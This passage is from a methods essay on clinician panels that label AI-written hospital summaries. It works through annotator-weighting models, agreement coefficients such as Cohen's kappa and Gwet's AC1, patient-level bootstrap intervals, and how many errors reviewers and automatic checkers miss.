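4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of step 3 that translates easily to charts. Suppose 20% of statements are unsupported, and three annotators have these records:

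| Annotator | Unsupported statements correctly flagged | Supported statements wrongly flagged | Verdict on this statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 40% | Unsupported |
| Ben | 65% | 30% | Unsupported |
| Carla | 90% | 20% | Supported |

To compare the two possible labels, multiply how common each one is by the chance that the annotators would give these verdicts if it were correct:

- Unsupported: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
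- Supported: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the statement is unsupported is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators flagged it. Based on Ana's and Ben's verdicts alone, it would be about 50%, because both often flag supported statements. Carla rarely misses an unsupported statement, so the fact that she did not flag this one lowers the probability to 11%. Even if half of all statements were unsupported, her verdict would still outweigh theirs, and the probability would be 34%.

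The method accounts for each annotator's habits as well as their overall accuracy. If an annotator flags almost everything, it gives little weight to their flags and a lot to their Supported verdicts. It also gives a probability for each label, which helps researchers choose which statements to review.

These advantages depend on having enough labels from each person. Suppose an annotator labels 100 statements, of which ten are unsupported, and flags seven of the ten. Even if researchers knew all the true labels, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors this annotator catches would run from about 35% to 93%. Weights based on such an estimate would mostly reflect chance. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word meanings, with up to 25 labels per item from online workers, far more than a clinician panel can usually collect.

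Each clinician in VeriFact-BHC gave about 1,600 verdicts, but on only 12 patients. With three possible verdicts, the method has to estimate six rates for each clinician, or 150 for the whole panel. Because clinicians shared so few patients, it could also wrongly rate a clinician as careless when their patients' charts were confusing.

It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If two clinicians search for "heart attack" and both overlook "NSTEMI", their agreement raises the method's estimate of their skill and lowers its estimate of the colleague who found the note. Koomullil found that three language models all differed from the human reference on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% that independent mistakes would have produced. Clinicians may share fewer mistakes than models do, but their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

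For a small clinician panel, this kind of weighting is therefore better for choosing which statements to review than for replacing the review. Including some statements with carefully checked labels would make the estimates of each annotator's accuracy more trustworthy, because they would no longer depend only on the other annotators' verdicts.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

When researchers publish only the final labels, no one else can try settling the disagreements differently. Cecil and Freedman point out that Hegselmann and colleagues collected several judgements for their dataset of patient summaries but released only the consensus. Readers can't tell which labels were unanimous and which followed a long argument. VeriFact-BHC includes the individual verdicts, so other researchers can find and review the 2–1 votes, or test a checker on unanimous statements alone.

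Researchers can also use the votes as a distribution. If two of three clinicians chose Supported and one chose Not Supported, researchers would record the statement as two thirds Supported and one third Not Supported. A checker that chose Not Supported would then get some credit for agreeing with one clinician. Under a single label of Supported, it would be scored as if all three clinicians had disagreed with it.

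Keeping the distribution of labels suits differences of interpretation. But if two of three clinicians overlook a note, the distribution counts their oversight as a medical opinion with twice the weight of the correct label. Reviewers should record whether annotators disagreed because of missed evidence, a different interpretation, conflicting notes or an unclear claim. Researchers could then correct the oversights and keep the distribution for the other disagreements.

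Individual verdicts also show how much a headline figure depends on who did the labelling. When Koomullil repeated the funding estimate with each reader's labels, the results differed by as much as $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the sampling interval. An estimate based on one reader would therefore have looked far more certain than it was. Anyone with VeriFact-BHC can run a similar check by calculating the error rate from the majority labels, from unanimous rejections alone, and from every statement that at least one clinician objected to.

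## Measuring agreement between annotators

Readers can trust a panel's labels more if its members often reached the same verdicts independently. Researchers measure this agreement with several statistics, and the same set of verdicts can score 0.49 on one and 0.98 on another. The gap is widest when one verdict is rare, as it usually is when a panel looks for unsupported statements in mostly accurate text.

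### Percent agreement

Suppose two clinicians, Ruth and Omar, label the same 1,000 statements.

| | Omar: unsupported | Omar: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth: unsupported** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Ruth: supported** | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 10 + 970 = 980 statements, so their percent agreement is 98%.

For larger panels, researchers average pairwise agreement over all statements. Each verdict chosen by m of the r annotators adds m(m − 1) / [r(r − 1)] to the statement's score, so a 2–1 vote scores one third.

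Ruth and Omar agreed on 98% of the statements, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance. If each had flagged 2% of the statements at random, without opening a chart, they would have agreed on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them, and nearly all of those would have been statements they both accepted.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected coefficients all have the same form. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is

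(A − E) / (1 − E)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. These coefficients differ in how they define the agreement expected by chance.

**Cohen's kappa** calculates E from each annotator's own rate of choosing each verdict. E is the probability that the two would agree if they kept those rates but chose their verdicts independently. Here E is the 96.08% above, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. Cohen's kappa suits two people who both label every statement. In VeriFact-BHC, researchers could calculate it only for pairs of clinicians who happened to share a patient.

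**Fleiss' kappa** works for larger panels. Here E is the sum of πₖ², where πₖ is the share of all verdicts, pooled across clinicians, that were k. Every statement must have the same number of verdicts, but different clinicians can judge different statements, as in VeriFact-BHC. Ruth and Omar flag at the same rate, so Fleiss' kappa is also 0.49 for them.

**Krippendorff's alpha** can be used when some verdicts are missing, though it leaves out statements that only one person labelled. If no verdicts are missing, it uses the same E as Fleiss' kappa and raises A slightly to correct for small samples. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, questions whether anyone has shown that this correction is needed. With 1,000 statements, the correction only raises observed agreement from 98% to 98.001%, and alpha is still 0.49.

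Alpha can be misleading if the number of verdicts on a statement depends on the verdicts themselves. For example, if researchers ask a third clinician to label only the statements on which the first two disagree, the third will often side with one of them, which creates an agreeing pair and raises alpha. Researchers who use this design should calculate agreement from the first two verdicts alone.

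**Gwet's AC1** works for two or more annotators. E is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) over the q possible verdicts, divided by q − 1. For Ruth and Omar, E is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98.

| Coefficient | When it applies | Chance agreement for Ruth and Omar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two people label everything | 0.961 | 0.49 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Equal numbers of verdicts, possibly from different people | 0.961 | 0.49 |
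| Krippendorff's alpha | Some verdicts are missing | 0.961 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more annotators | 0.039 | 0.98 |

If the verdicts have a natural order, such as minor and critical errors, weighted versions of these coefficients can give partial credit for verdicts that are close but not identical. VeriFact's three verdicts have no obvious order, so the unweighted versions are appropriate.

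When verdicts are evenly balanced, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. In an AgreeStat example, two raters agree on 75 of 100 cases and use both categories about equally often. Cohen's kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50. If half of the statements had been unsupported and Ruth and Omar had still agreed on 98%, both coefficients would have been 0.96.

### Agreement on one verdict

A simpler approach is to measure agreement on the unsupported statements alone. Let a be the number of statements that both annotators flag, and let b and c be the numbers that each flags alone. Agreement on the flagged category is

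2a / (2a + b + c)

Ruth and Omar's agreement on flagged statements is 20 / (20 + 10 + 10) = 0.50. Each flagged 20 statements, and 10 of those were the same. Their agreement on supported statements is 0.99.

For two annotators, this is the same number as F1, which researchers often use to score software. If we treat Ruth's verdicts as the correct answers, Omar's precision is the share of his flags that she also made, and his recall is the share of her flags that he also made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Swapping the annotators' roles swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

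The formula leaves out the 970 statements that both annotators accepted, so adding thousands of easy statements to the dataset would not improve the score. This makes the score the most useful single figure for a panel looking for rare errors.

It still doesn't show who is right. There might have been only 10 errors, all caught by both Ruth and Omar, who each also wrongly flagged about 1% of the sound statements. Or there might have been 40 errors, with each clinician catching half and raising no false alarms. In that case, they both caught 10, each caught another 10 alone, and both missed the remaining 10. Both explanations produce the table above, but the true error rate is 1% in the first case and 4% in the second.

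### The dispute over AC1

Gwet's defense of AC1 in AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* starts from the premise that raters classify "textbook" cases with little error and guess, if at all, only on hard ones. When two clinicians both find "history of COPD" in an attending physician's note, their agreement is not due to chance. Cohen's formula nevertheless calculates chance agreement as though every verdict were independent of the chart's contents.

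Gwet instead estimates how many verdicts were guesses and assumes that a guesser picks each verdict with equal probability. With two verdicts, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π), where π is the average flagging rate. For Ruth and Omar this is 7.8%, or about 78 statements. They would have agreed by chance on half of those, or 39. Excluding these 39, they agreed on 941 of the remaining 961 statements, or 98%.

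In Gwet's example of an excessive correction for chance agreement, two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes. They agreed on 65% of the patients, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.32, compared with 0.53 for AC1. Their agreement was 0.85 for the most common syndrome but only 0.21 and 0.39 for the other two, which suggests that the low kappa reflected real disagreement about the less common syndromes.

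Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, object that the chance-agreement term in AC1 is an expected rate of disagreement. If two independent annotators each flag 2% of statements, the probability that they disagree on a statement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is the figure AC1 uses for chance agreement. As a result, AC1 rises as verdicts become more lopsided, even though lopsided verdicts make agreement easier.

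In one example, two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree as often as those rates allow. They still agree on 80% of cases, because each rates only 10% negative. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

Gwet's estimate of guessing also depends entirely on how balanced the verdicts are. This is a poor guide for chart review, because an annotator who stops reading and accepts everything produces very lopsided verdicts. Here is how the measures change if Ruth and Omar behave differently:

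| What happened | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 20, with 10 in common | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Each flags 20, with none in common | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Ruth flags 20, Omar accepts all 1,000 unread | 98% | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are the same whether Omar does the work or skips it.

Gwet's account of how clinicians label easy statements is more realistic than Cohen's, but that does not make AC1 a good measure of whether clinicians can find errors. Vach and Gerke find AC1's comparison with expected disagreement counterintuitive, but they leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role.

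High agreement and low kappa do not contradict each other if the two figures measure different things, though researchers often call the combination the kappa paradox and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it "highly contradictory". As unsupported statements become rarer, Cohen's kappa approaches agreement on the unsupported category, while AC1 approaches plain percent agreement. In the worked table, kappa is already 0.49 when agreement on the unsupported category is 0.50, and AC1 is 0.98 when percent agreement is 98%. Researchers who report percent agreement and agreement on the unsupported category therefore give readers nearly all the information that either coefficient would add, without having to assume how people guess.

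Kappa and AC1 both remain popular. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes kappa's persistence partly to the lack of alternatives in statistical software. According to Vach and Gerke, AC1 became more popular after Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, compared the two on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients (*A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, 2013).

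### Rare errors in real panels

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full counts for two clinicians who labelled the same summaries. CARE is a system that flags passages of a medical summary for review. The clinicians checked summaries of doctor-patient conversations, hospital notes, and the findings sections of chest X-ray reports. The summaries of hospital notes are the most similar to those in VeriFact-BHC.

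Bedi and colleagues report kappa and F1. The percent agreement and AC1 in this table follow from their counts.

| | Conversations | Hospital notes | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences | 465 | 228 | 79 |
| Both clinicians flagged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Only one flagged | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Percent agreement | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
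| F1 on unsupported sentences | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The three tasks look about equally easy by percent agreement or AC1, but on the hospital summaries, at least one of the two clinicians flagged 14 sentences and both flagged only 4 of them. One clinician flagged 12 sentences and the other 6, so an error rate based on the first clinician's labels would have been twice as high as one based on the second's. They also disagreed on whether 6 of the 16 hospital summaries contained any unsupported sentences.

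The F1 of 0.80 for X-ray reports is based on only three flagged sentences. One more sentence flagged by only one clinician would have reduced it to 0.67. Even the gap between 0.44 and 0.80 for the larger sets is uncertain, because there were only 15 or 16 documents of each kind.

Bedi and colleagues also calculated F1 with supported sentences as the category of interest and got 0.98 or 0.99 for all three kinds. They point out that these scores mainly reflect agreement on supported content, since about 95% of the sentences were supported. A paper that reports an F1 for its annotators should therefore state which category the score refers to.

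Low kappa can also have more than one cause within the same dataset. In the Japanese notes from Yoshihara and colleagues, the three physicians had 93.9% agreement on yes-or-no symptoms and were unanimous 91.1% of the time, but their pooled Fleiss' kappa was only 0.31. Yoshihara and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely most symptoms appeared. That is a reasonable explanation for a symptom like dizziness, which appeared in only 3 of the 622 notes in their training set.

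Rarity can't explain the low kappa for fever, which appeared in 59% of the notes. Kappa was about 0.02 before the physicians agreed on a single definition of fever. If they had blamed every low kappa on rarity, they might have missed a problem that was easy to fix.

Results for individual items helped to separate the two causes. For instance, all three physicians recorded the same body temperature in 71.8% of the notes, but the same vaccination description in 99.5%. Because the tasks differ so much, average agreement across them is a poor guide to agreement on any one.

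### VeriFact's agreement figures

Chung and colleagues use percent agreement as their main measure and AC1 as a secondary one, which they chose because it is relatively insensitive to imbalance between the labels. They do not report Fleiss' kappa, but readers can calculate it from the two figures they do report. Rearranging the formula for AC1 gives its chance term:

E = (A − AC1) / (1 − AC1)

With three verdicts, the sum of πₖ² is 1 − 2E, so

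Fleiss' kappa = 1 − (1 − A) / 2E

For atomic claims from doctor-written text, A is 0.733 and AC1 is 0.64. These values give an E of about 0.26 and a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.48. The last column of the table gives ranges because the published figures are rounded.

| Statements | Percent agreement | AC1 | Fleiss' kappa (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims from model-written text | 88.5% | 0.88 | 0.32 or lower |
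| Sentences from model-written text | 84.7% | 0.83 | 0.41 or lower |
| Atomic claims from doctor-written text | 73.3% | 0.64 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Sentences from doctor-written text | 66.6% | 0.52 | 0.43–0.47 |

Percent agreement and AC1 are higher for model-written text, but Fleiss' kappa is higher for doctor-written text. Clinicians accepted most of what the model wrote, so they usually agreed, but they seldom flagged the same statements. The doctors' text contained many details missing from the available notes, so clinicians often chose Not Addressed and more often gave that verdict to the same statements.

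The two rankings are both correct because they measure different things. A second clinician is more likely to give the same verdict on a randomly chosen statement if it is a model-written claim. But the 88.5% figure greatly overstates how well clinicians agree on which statements are unsupported. This difference also matters when researchers use these labels to judge an AI system.

Annotators agree less on sentences than on atomic claims, probably not only because some sentences combine several claims. In doctor-written text, fragments and instructions may also account for some of the gap.

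### Statements with at least one objection

Agreement falls to 31–34% on the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, with AC1 between 0.00 and 0.09. This might suggest that clinicians do no better than guessing when a statement could be wrong.

Most of the fall comes from how the statements were selected. Requiring at least one Not Supported verdict removes every statement that all three clinicians accepted, and those statements accounted for most of the agreement. Since a 2–1 vote always scores one third, a figure near 33% means that most of the remaining statements had 2–1 votes and that the few unanimous votes roughly offset the three-way splits. The figure would be about the same whether the lone clinician usually objected to the statement or accepted it.

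Even a very good panel can show low agreement on the statements that at least one clinician flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are errors, and each of three clinicians independently catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the sound statements. Their pairwise agreement is 95% over all the statements, but only 56% over those with at least one flag, because about half of those are sound statements that a single clinician flagged by mistake.

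The near-zero AC1 is no more informative. With three verdicts, the chance term in AC1 is at most one third. Selecting disputed statements makes the mix of verdicts more even, which pushes the chance term towards that limit, and also lowers observed agreement to about one third. AC1 is then near zero because its numerator is observed agreement minus the chance term.

VeriFact's panel looks weaker than the hypothetical one, because 56% is well above 31–34%. The main finding is that unanimous objections were rare, at about 4–8% of the subset.

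Chung and colleagues conclude from these figures that most disagreement among clinicians occurs where at least one of them chose Not Supported or Not Addressed, but the same selection affects this conclusion. All disagreement meets that condition, because clinicians who all choose Supported agree. The 65.8–88.7% agreement on statements with at least one Supported verdict is not a fair comparison either, because that subset keeps all the unanimous Supported votes.

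A better measure would be how often, when one clinician labels a statement Not Supported, another clinician reviewing the same statement does too. The published totals allow any value from about 11% to 53%, depending on how many of the 2–1 votes went against the statement. Chung and colleagues have released the individual verdicts, so anyone with access to the dataset could calculate the exact value.

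Annotators agreed more often about Not Addressed verdicts on doctor-written text than on model-written text. Among doctor-written statements with at least one Not Addressed verdict, agreement was 45.7% for claims and 50.7% for sentences. Since a 2–1 vote scores only 33%, the votes must have been unanimous for at least 19% of these claims and 26% of these sentences. For the same subsets of model-written text, agreement was only about 31%.

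### Confidence intervals

Chung and colleagues report 88.5% agreement on model-written claims, with a 95% confidence interval of 87.9–89.4%. The interval shows how much the figure might change if researchers repeated the study with a different sample. They calculated it by bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 1,000 new samples from the existing data and recalculating agreement for each.

If researchers compute a confidence interval for agreement by drawing individual statements, they treat each statement as independent evidence. But labels for the same patient depend on one chart and the same three annotators, so disagreements cluster and the interval will be too narrow.

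Drawing whole patients avoids this:

1. Draw 100 patients at random from the 100 in the dataset, allowing repeats.
2. Include all the statements about each patient, twice if the patient was drawn twice.
3. Calculate agreement.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Chung and colleagues do not mention drawing patients rather than individual statements, and their intervals are about as narrow as drawing statements would make them. By a common approximation, if there are m statements per patient and the correlation between scores for the same patient is ρ, the interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The median model-written summary has 28 claims, so a modest correlation of 0.05 would widen the interval by a factor of about 1.5, from 1.5 percentage points to about 2.3. The true correlation may differ, but researchers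 can estimate it from the released verdicts.

That would still be a fairly precise estimate, because VeriFact-BHC has many patients. The problem can be more serious in smaller studies. Bedi and colleagues drew whole documents to calculate intervals for their clinicians' agreement on omissions, meaning important source sentences that a summary left out. For the doctor–patient conversations, F1 was 0.72, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.87. The clinicians had labelled 826 source sentences, but these came from only 15 documents. Treating the sentences as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 0.59 to 0.85.

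Yoshihara and colleagues drew whole patients 2,000 times to calculate intervals for their models' scores, and the same method works for agreement between physicians.

Drawing only patients at random treats the 25 VeriFact clinicians as fixed, so the interval describes how much they would agree on other patients, not how much another hospital's clinicians would. Estimating agreement among other clinicians would require enough annotators to draw them at random too, and a design in which annotators share more patients.

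Researchers should also check how their software calculates confidence intervals. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet found that a widely used variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals, although SPSS and other packages had implemented it.

### Why verbal scales mislead

Many papers translate agreement coefficients into words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

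| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries of their scale were arbitrary but still recommended it as a useful guide.

Landis and Koch designed their scale for kappa, but researchers often apply it to AC1. On this scale, Ruth and Omar's agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. It would still be "almost perfect" by AC1 even if Omar had accepted all 1,000 statements without reading any charts. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the scale for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. They trace the practice to Wongpakaran and colleagues.

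Using a single cut-off for both coefficients causes the same problem. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, classifies a kappa or AC1 of 0.80 or more as excellent.

Even for kappa, a word like "moderate" doesn't show whether the labels are good enough for their intended use. Ruth and Omar's labels might be good enough to show that one summarizer makes far more errors than another. But they would be a poor basis for telling a hospital that its summaries contain no dangerous errors, because either clinician might be missing half of them.

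### What to report

Researchers should start with the counts, because readers can calculate every other figure from them. For two annotators, the counts fit in a small table like Ruth and Omar's. For three, researchers can list how many statements received each combination of verdicts, such as two Supported and one Not Supported. With three possible verdicts, the list has only ten entries. Such a list would have made the calculations about VeriFact's unanimous objections unnecessary.

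The paper's text should give percent agreement and the agreement on each verdict. One chance-corrected coefficient is enough if the paper names it and shows how common each verdict was. Fleiss' kappa would be a sensible choice for VeriFact-BHC, or Krippendorff's alpha if some verdicts were missing. Researchers who prefer AC1 should also report a kappa, since AC1 alone adds little to percent agreement when errors are rare.

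Ruth and Omar's results could be reported as follows: "Each clinician labelled 20 of 1,000 statements unsupported, with 10 in common. They agreed on 98% of all statements, with agreement of 0.50 on unsupported statements and a Cohen's kappa of 0.49." A real report would also give the number of patients and confidence intervals calculated by resampling patients rather than individual statements.

These figures should come from the verdicts annotators gave before any discussion or correction. If the panel later changes a definition, as the Japanese physicians did for fever, the original agreement no longer describes the final labels. The researchers should then have annotators independently label a new sample under the new definition and report agreement on that sample too.

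Agreement should be reported separately for each kind of text. In VeriFact-BHC, whether model-written or doctor-written text had higher agreement depended on the measure used, which a single average would have hidden.

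## Errors that the panel misses

Clinicians who overlook the same error agree with each other, so a high agreement score doesn't show that a panel found most of the errors. Researchers can estimate how many errors the panel missed by having other people search the text again, or by planting errors and counting how many the panel finds. Neither check helps much when the chart itself is wrong or incomplete.

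### Searching a second time

Cecil and Freedman built MDHJudgments, a dataset of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. For 140 answers, they told the chatbot to include a factual error. The first readers were eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They went through each answer one section at a time, usually a line or a paragraph, and marked those that contained errors.

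At least two readers checked each of 1,741 sections that made factual claims. A section's readers all accepted it in 1,333 cases, disagreed in 402, and all marked an error in only 6.

Cecil and Freedman then had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors, and it flagged 389 sections that no reader had marked. They sent 834 sections to two new groups of reviewers: the 389 that GPT-5 had flagged, the disputed sections and 43 others. Twenty-one general practitioners judged the sections from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers looked for published evidence.

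The general practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834 sections. Even if all 445 sections from the other sources contained errors, at least 247 of the 692 must have been sections that only GPT-5 had flagged and every first reader had accepted.

The table shows how the first readers and GPT-5 scored against three versions of the reference labels. Precision is the share of flags that were correct.

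| Who was scored | Who settled the reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual first readers | General practitioners | 87% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | General practitioners | 90% | 71% |
| Individual first readers | Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | Nobody: unanimous first readings only | 2% | 83% |

When a first reader marked an error, the reviewers usually agreed, but the readers found only about a fifth of the errors. Larger panels voting by majority would not have found more, because when most readers miss an error, a majority vote is even less likely to catch it than a single reader is.

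If researchers trust unanimous labels, as in the last row, the reference contains only six errors. GPT-5 found five of them, but it also flagged many sections that the readers had accepted, and all of those flags counted as false alarms. Most of its flags were probably right, but anyone who saw only that row would conclude that GPT-5 was useless for finding errors.

### How far to trust the 21%

The reviewers were an imperfect standard too. When two general practitioners reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, partly because they rarely chose "no error". Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. The two groups disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the sections. But the first readers' recall was almost the same whichever group settled the labels, so the low recall doesn't depend on one group's standards.

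A more serious problem is that the general practitioners who reviewed the sections saw comments from the first readers and GPT-5. They first judged each section without the comments, and found an error in 65% of judgements. If they saw no error or were unsure, they were then instructed to assume that the comments were correct and answer a second question. This added errors in another 20% of judgements. I would give those additions much less weight, because a reviewer who followed the instruction could hardly reject a plausible but wrong comment. The initial 65% is more convincing, although reviewers could go back and change their first answers.

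The two rounds also used different definitions of an error. The first readers had instructions not to check references, while the general practitioners could count a false citation as a minor error. Of the sections that the general practitioners judged to contain errors, 21% had comments about citations and 22% had comments about missing information. Some of the errors that the first readers missed were therefore outside their instructions. The different definitions can't explain all the missed errors, since in 35% of judgements the general practitioners initially found an error serious enough to hinder the patient's understanding or actions.

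GPT-5 also had an advantage, because its own flags helped determine which sections the reviewers saw. If another system found an error that GPT-5 and the first readers had missed, that finding would count as a false alarm. To see how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending any new flags for review. Against the general practitioners' labels, median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini. Both are still far above 21%, and the Gemini result is the fairer test because Gemini's flags weren't used to choose the sections.

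Nobody reviewed a random sample of the sections that both the readers and GPT-5 accepted. If those sections contain further errors, the true recall of both is lower than the figures in the table.

It is also uncertain how well these results apply to charts. The readers checked chatbot answers against general medical knowledge, whereas a chart panel has a fixed set of notes to search. VeriFact's annotators judged one statement at a time, which should make a false claim harder to overlook than it would be in a paragraph of correct ones. But they had thousands of words of notes to search for each patient, and a claim can look plausible until someone finds the one note that contradicts it. I expect a chart panel to miss many more errors than it invents, though probably not exactly four in five.

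Measured against the general practitioners' labels, the medical experts among the first readers found 12% of the errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, so these rates don't show that AI researchers are better at finding medical errors. A likely explanation is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on memory. This is another reason for a chart panel to make annotators record the note that supports each verdict.

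Ratings of whole answers missed even more errors. Most answers that had three or more sections and received the top accuracy rating contained an error in at least one section.

### The same check on MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman also tested an existing dataset, MedExpert, which contains chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. They chose 124 sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels and had medical experts review them.

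Experts reviewed 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with MedExpert's published labels. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and the experts found errors in 51 of them (78%). In the other 59, MedExpert's annotators had marked an error and GPT-5 had not. The experts agreed with the annotators on 32 of these and with GPT-5 on 27. The published labels therefore seem to include both missed errors and false alarms, and GPT-5 also missed errors that the annotators had caught.

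Part of the 78% comes from a difference in definitions. MedExpert's annotators were concerned with errors that could cause clinical harm, while Cecil and Freedman counted any incorrect information. One flagged claim was about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus, and a mistake about that is unlikely to hurt anyone. But another was about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the test, and a patient who believed a false answer might not seek help.

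The 78% also applies only to sections that GPT-5 flagged, so it isn't the share of MedExpert's labels that are wrong. Cecil and Freedman warn against reading their result as an audit of the dataset under its original definition.

### Missed errors in medical documents

Planting errors in the text shows more clearly which errors a panel misses, because the researchers know what the reviewers should find. *RadMatch* (2026) describes a test in which four radiologists read radiology reports that contained up to seven planted errors. Two of them read each report, without knowing how many errors it had.

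| Errors planted in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

Even if every report in the last row had only five planted errors, the radiologists logged 16% too few. Some of the shortfall may come from logging two related errors as one. The radiologists almost never reported errors in the clean reports. They were specialists looking for errors in short documents, so they had much better conditions than a doctor who signs a draft at the end of a shift.

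Doctors who edit drafts also miss errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model-written drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false detail, but the least experienced one left it in. This is only one error, but it was easy to check.

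In the New York University trial, confabulations also remained after residents edited the model-written hospital courses. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between these and the physicians' edited versions, and describes most of the confabulations as minor. The attending physicians who rated the texts attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Errors in order are hard to catch because each event did happen, so a reviewer has to compare several notes to see the problem.

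As part of their work on CARE, Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review and edit 25 documents each, some with CARE's flags and some without. Without flags, the clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinations. With flags, they removed or rewrote 56%. They edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, so the flags may not have caused the improvement. The 47% is also a poor measure of how many hallucinations they noticed. A clinician may rewrite a false sentence because it reads badly, and one of the three reported rewriting most summaries from scratch.

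Careful editing can remove most errors in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after clinicians corrected speech-recognition drafts. A doctor who corrects a dictated note usually remembers what they said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. Panel members have a harder task because they have never met the patient and a language model's mistakes tend to fit the surrounding text.

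Training reviewers to be wary of AI may not be enough to help them catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. The trial tested diagnosis, not chart review, so it is only indirect evidence about panels.

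### Adding candidates after the vote

A panel can use a model as Cecil and Freedman did. After the clinicians have committed to their verdicts, researchers run an automatic checker over the statements that everyone accepted. Clinicians then review the flagged statements and decide which ones are errors.

The reviewers should also see a random sample of statements that the checker did not flag, without being told which statements were flagged. If they know that every statement was flagged, they may become too ready to find fault. The sample corrects for this and also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both the panel and the checker missed.

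Suppose a panel unanimously accepts 1,000 statements. The checker flags 60 of them, and reviewers confirm 30 as errors. The reviewers also check a random 200 of the other 940 and find 2 errors. At that rate, the 940 would contain about 9 errors (940 × 2/200), so the panel missed about 39 in total.

The estimate of 9 is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 34, but without the random sample the researchers would have had no estimate of the errors that both the panel and the checker missed. Two runs of the same model tend to miss the same things, so a second checker built on a different model, or one clinician reading the whole chart, would probably help.

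### When the chart is wrong

Because a panel takes the chart as true, its labels repeat the chart's mistakes. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) reports 14 genuine errors in radiology reports from MIMIC-III, the collection that supplied VeriFact-BHC's charts, including errors in reports on head CT and MRI scans and ultrasounds of the neck arteries. The software looked for contradictions within a report, so it would have missed a report that consistently described the wrong side of the body.

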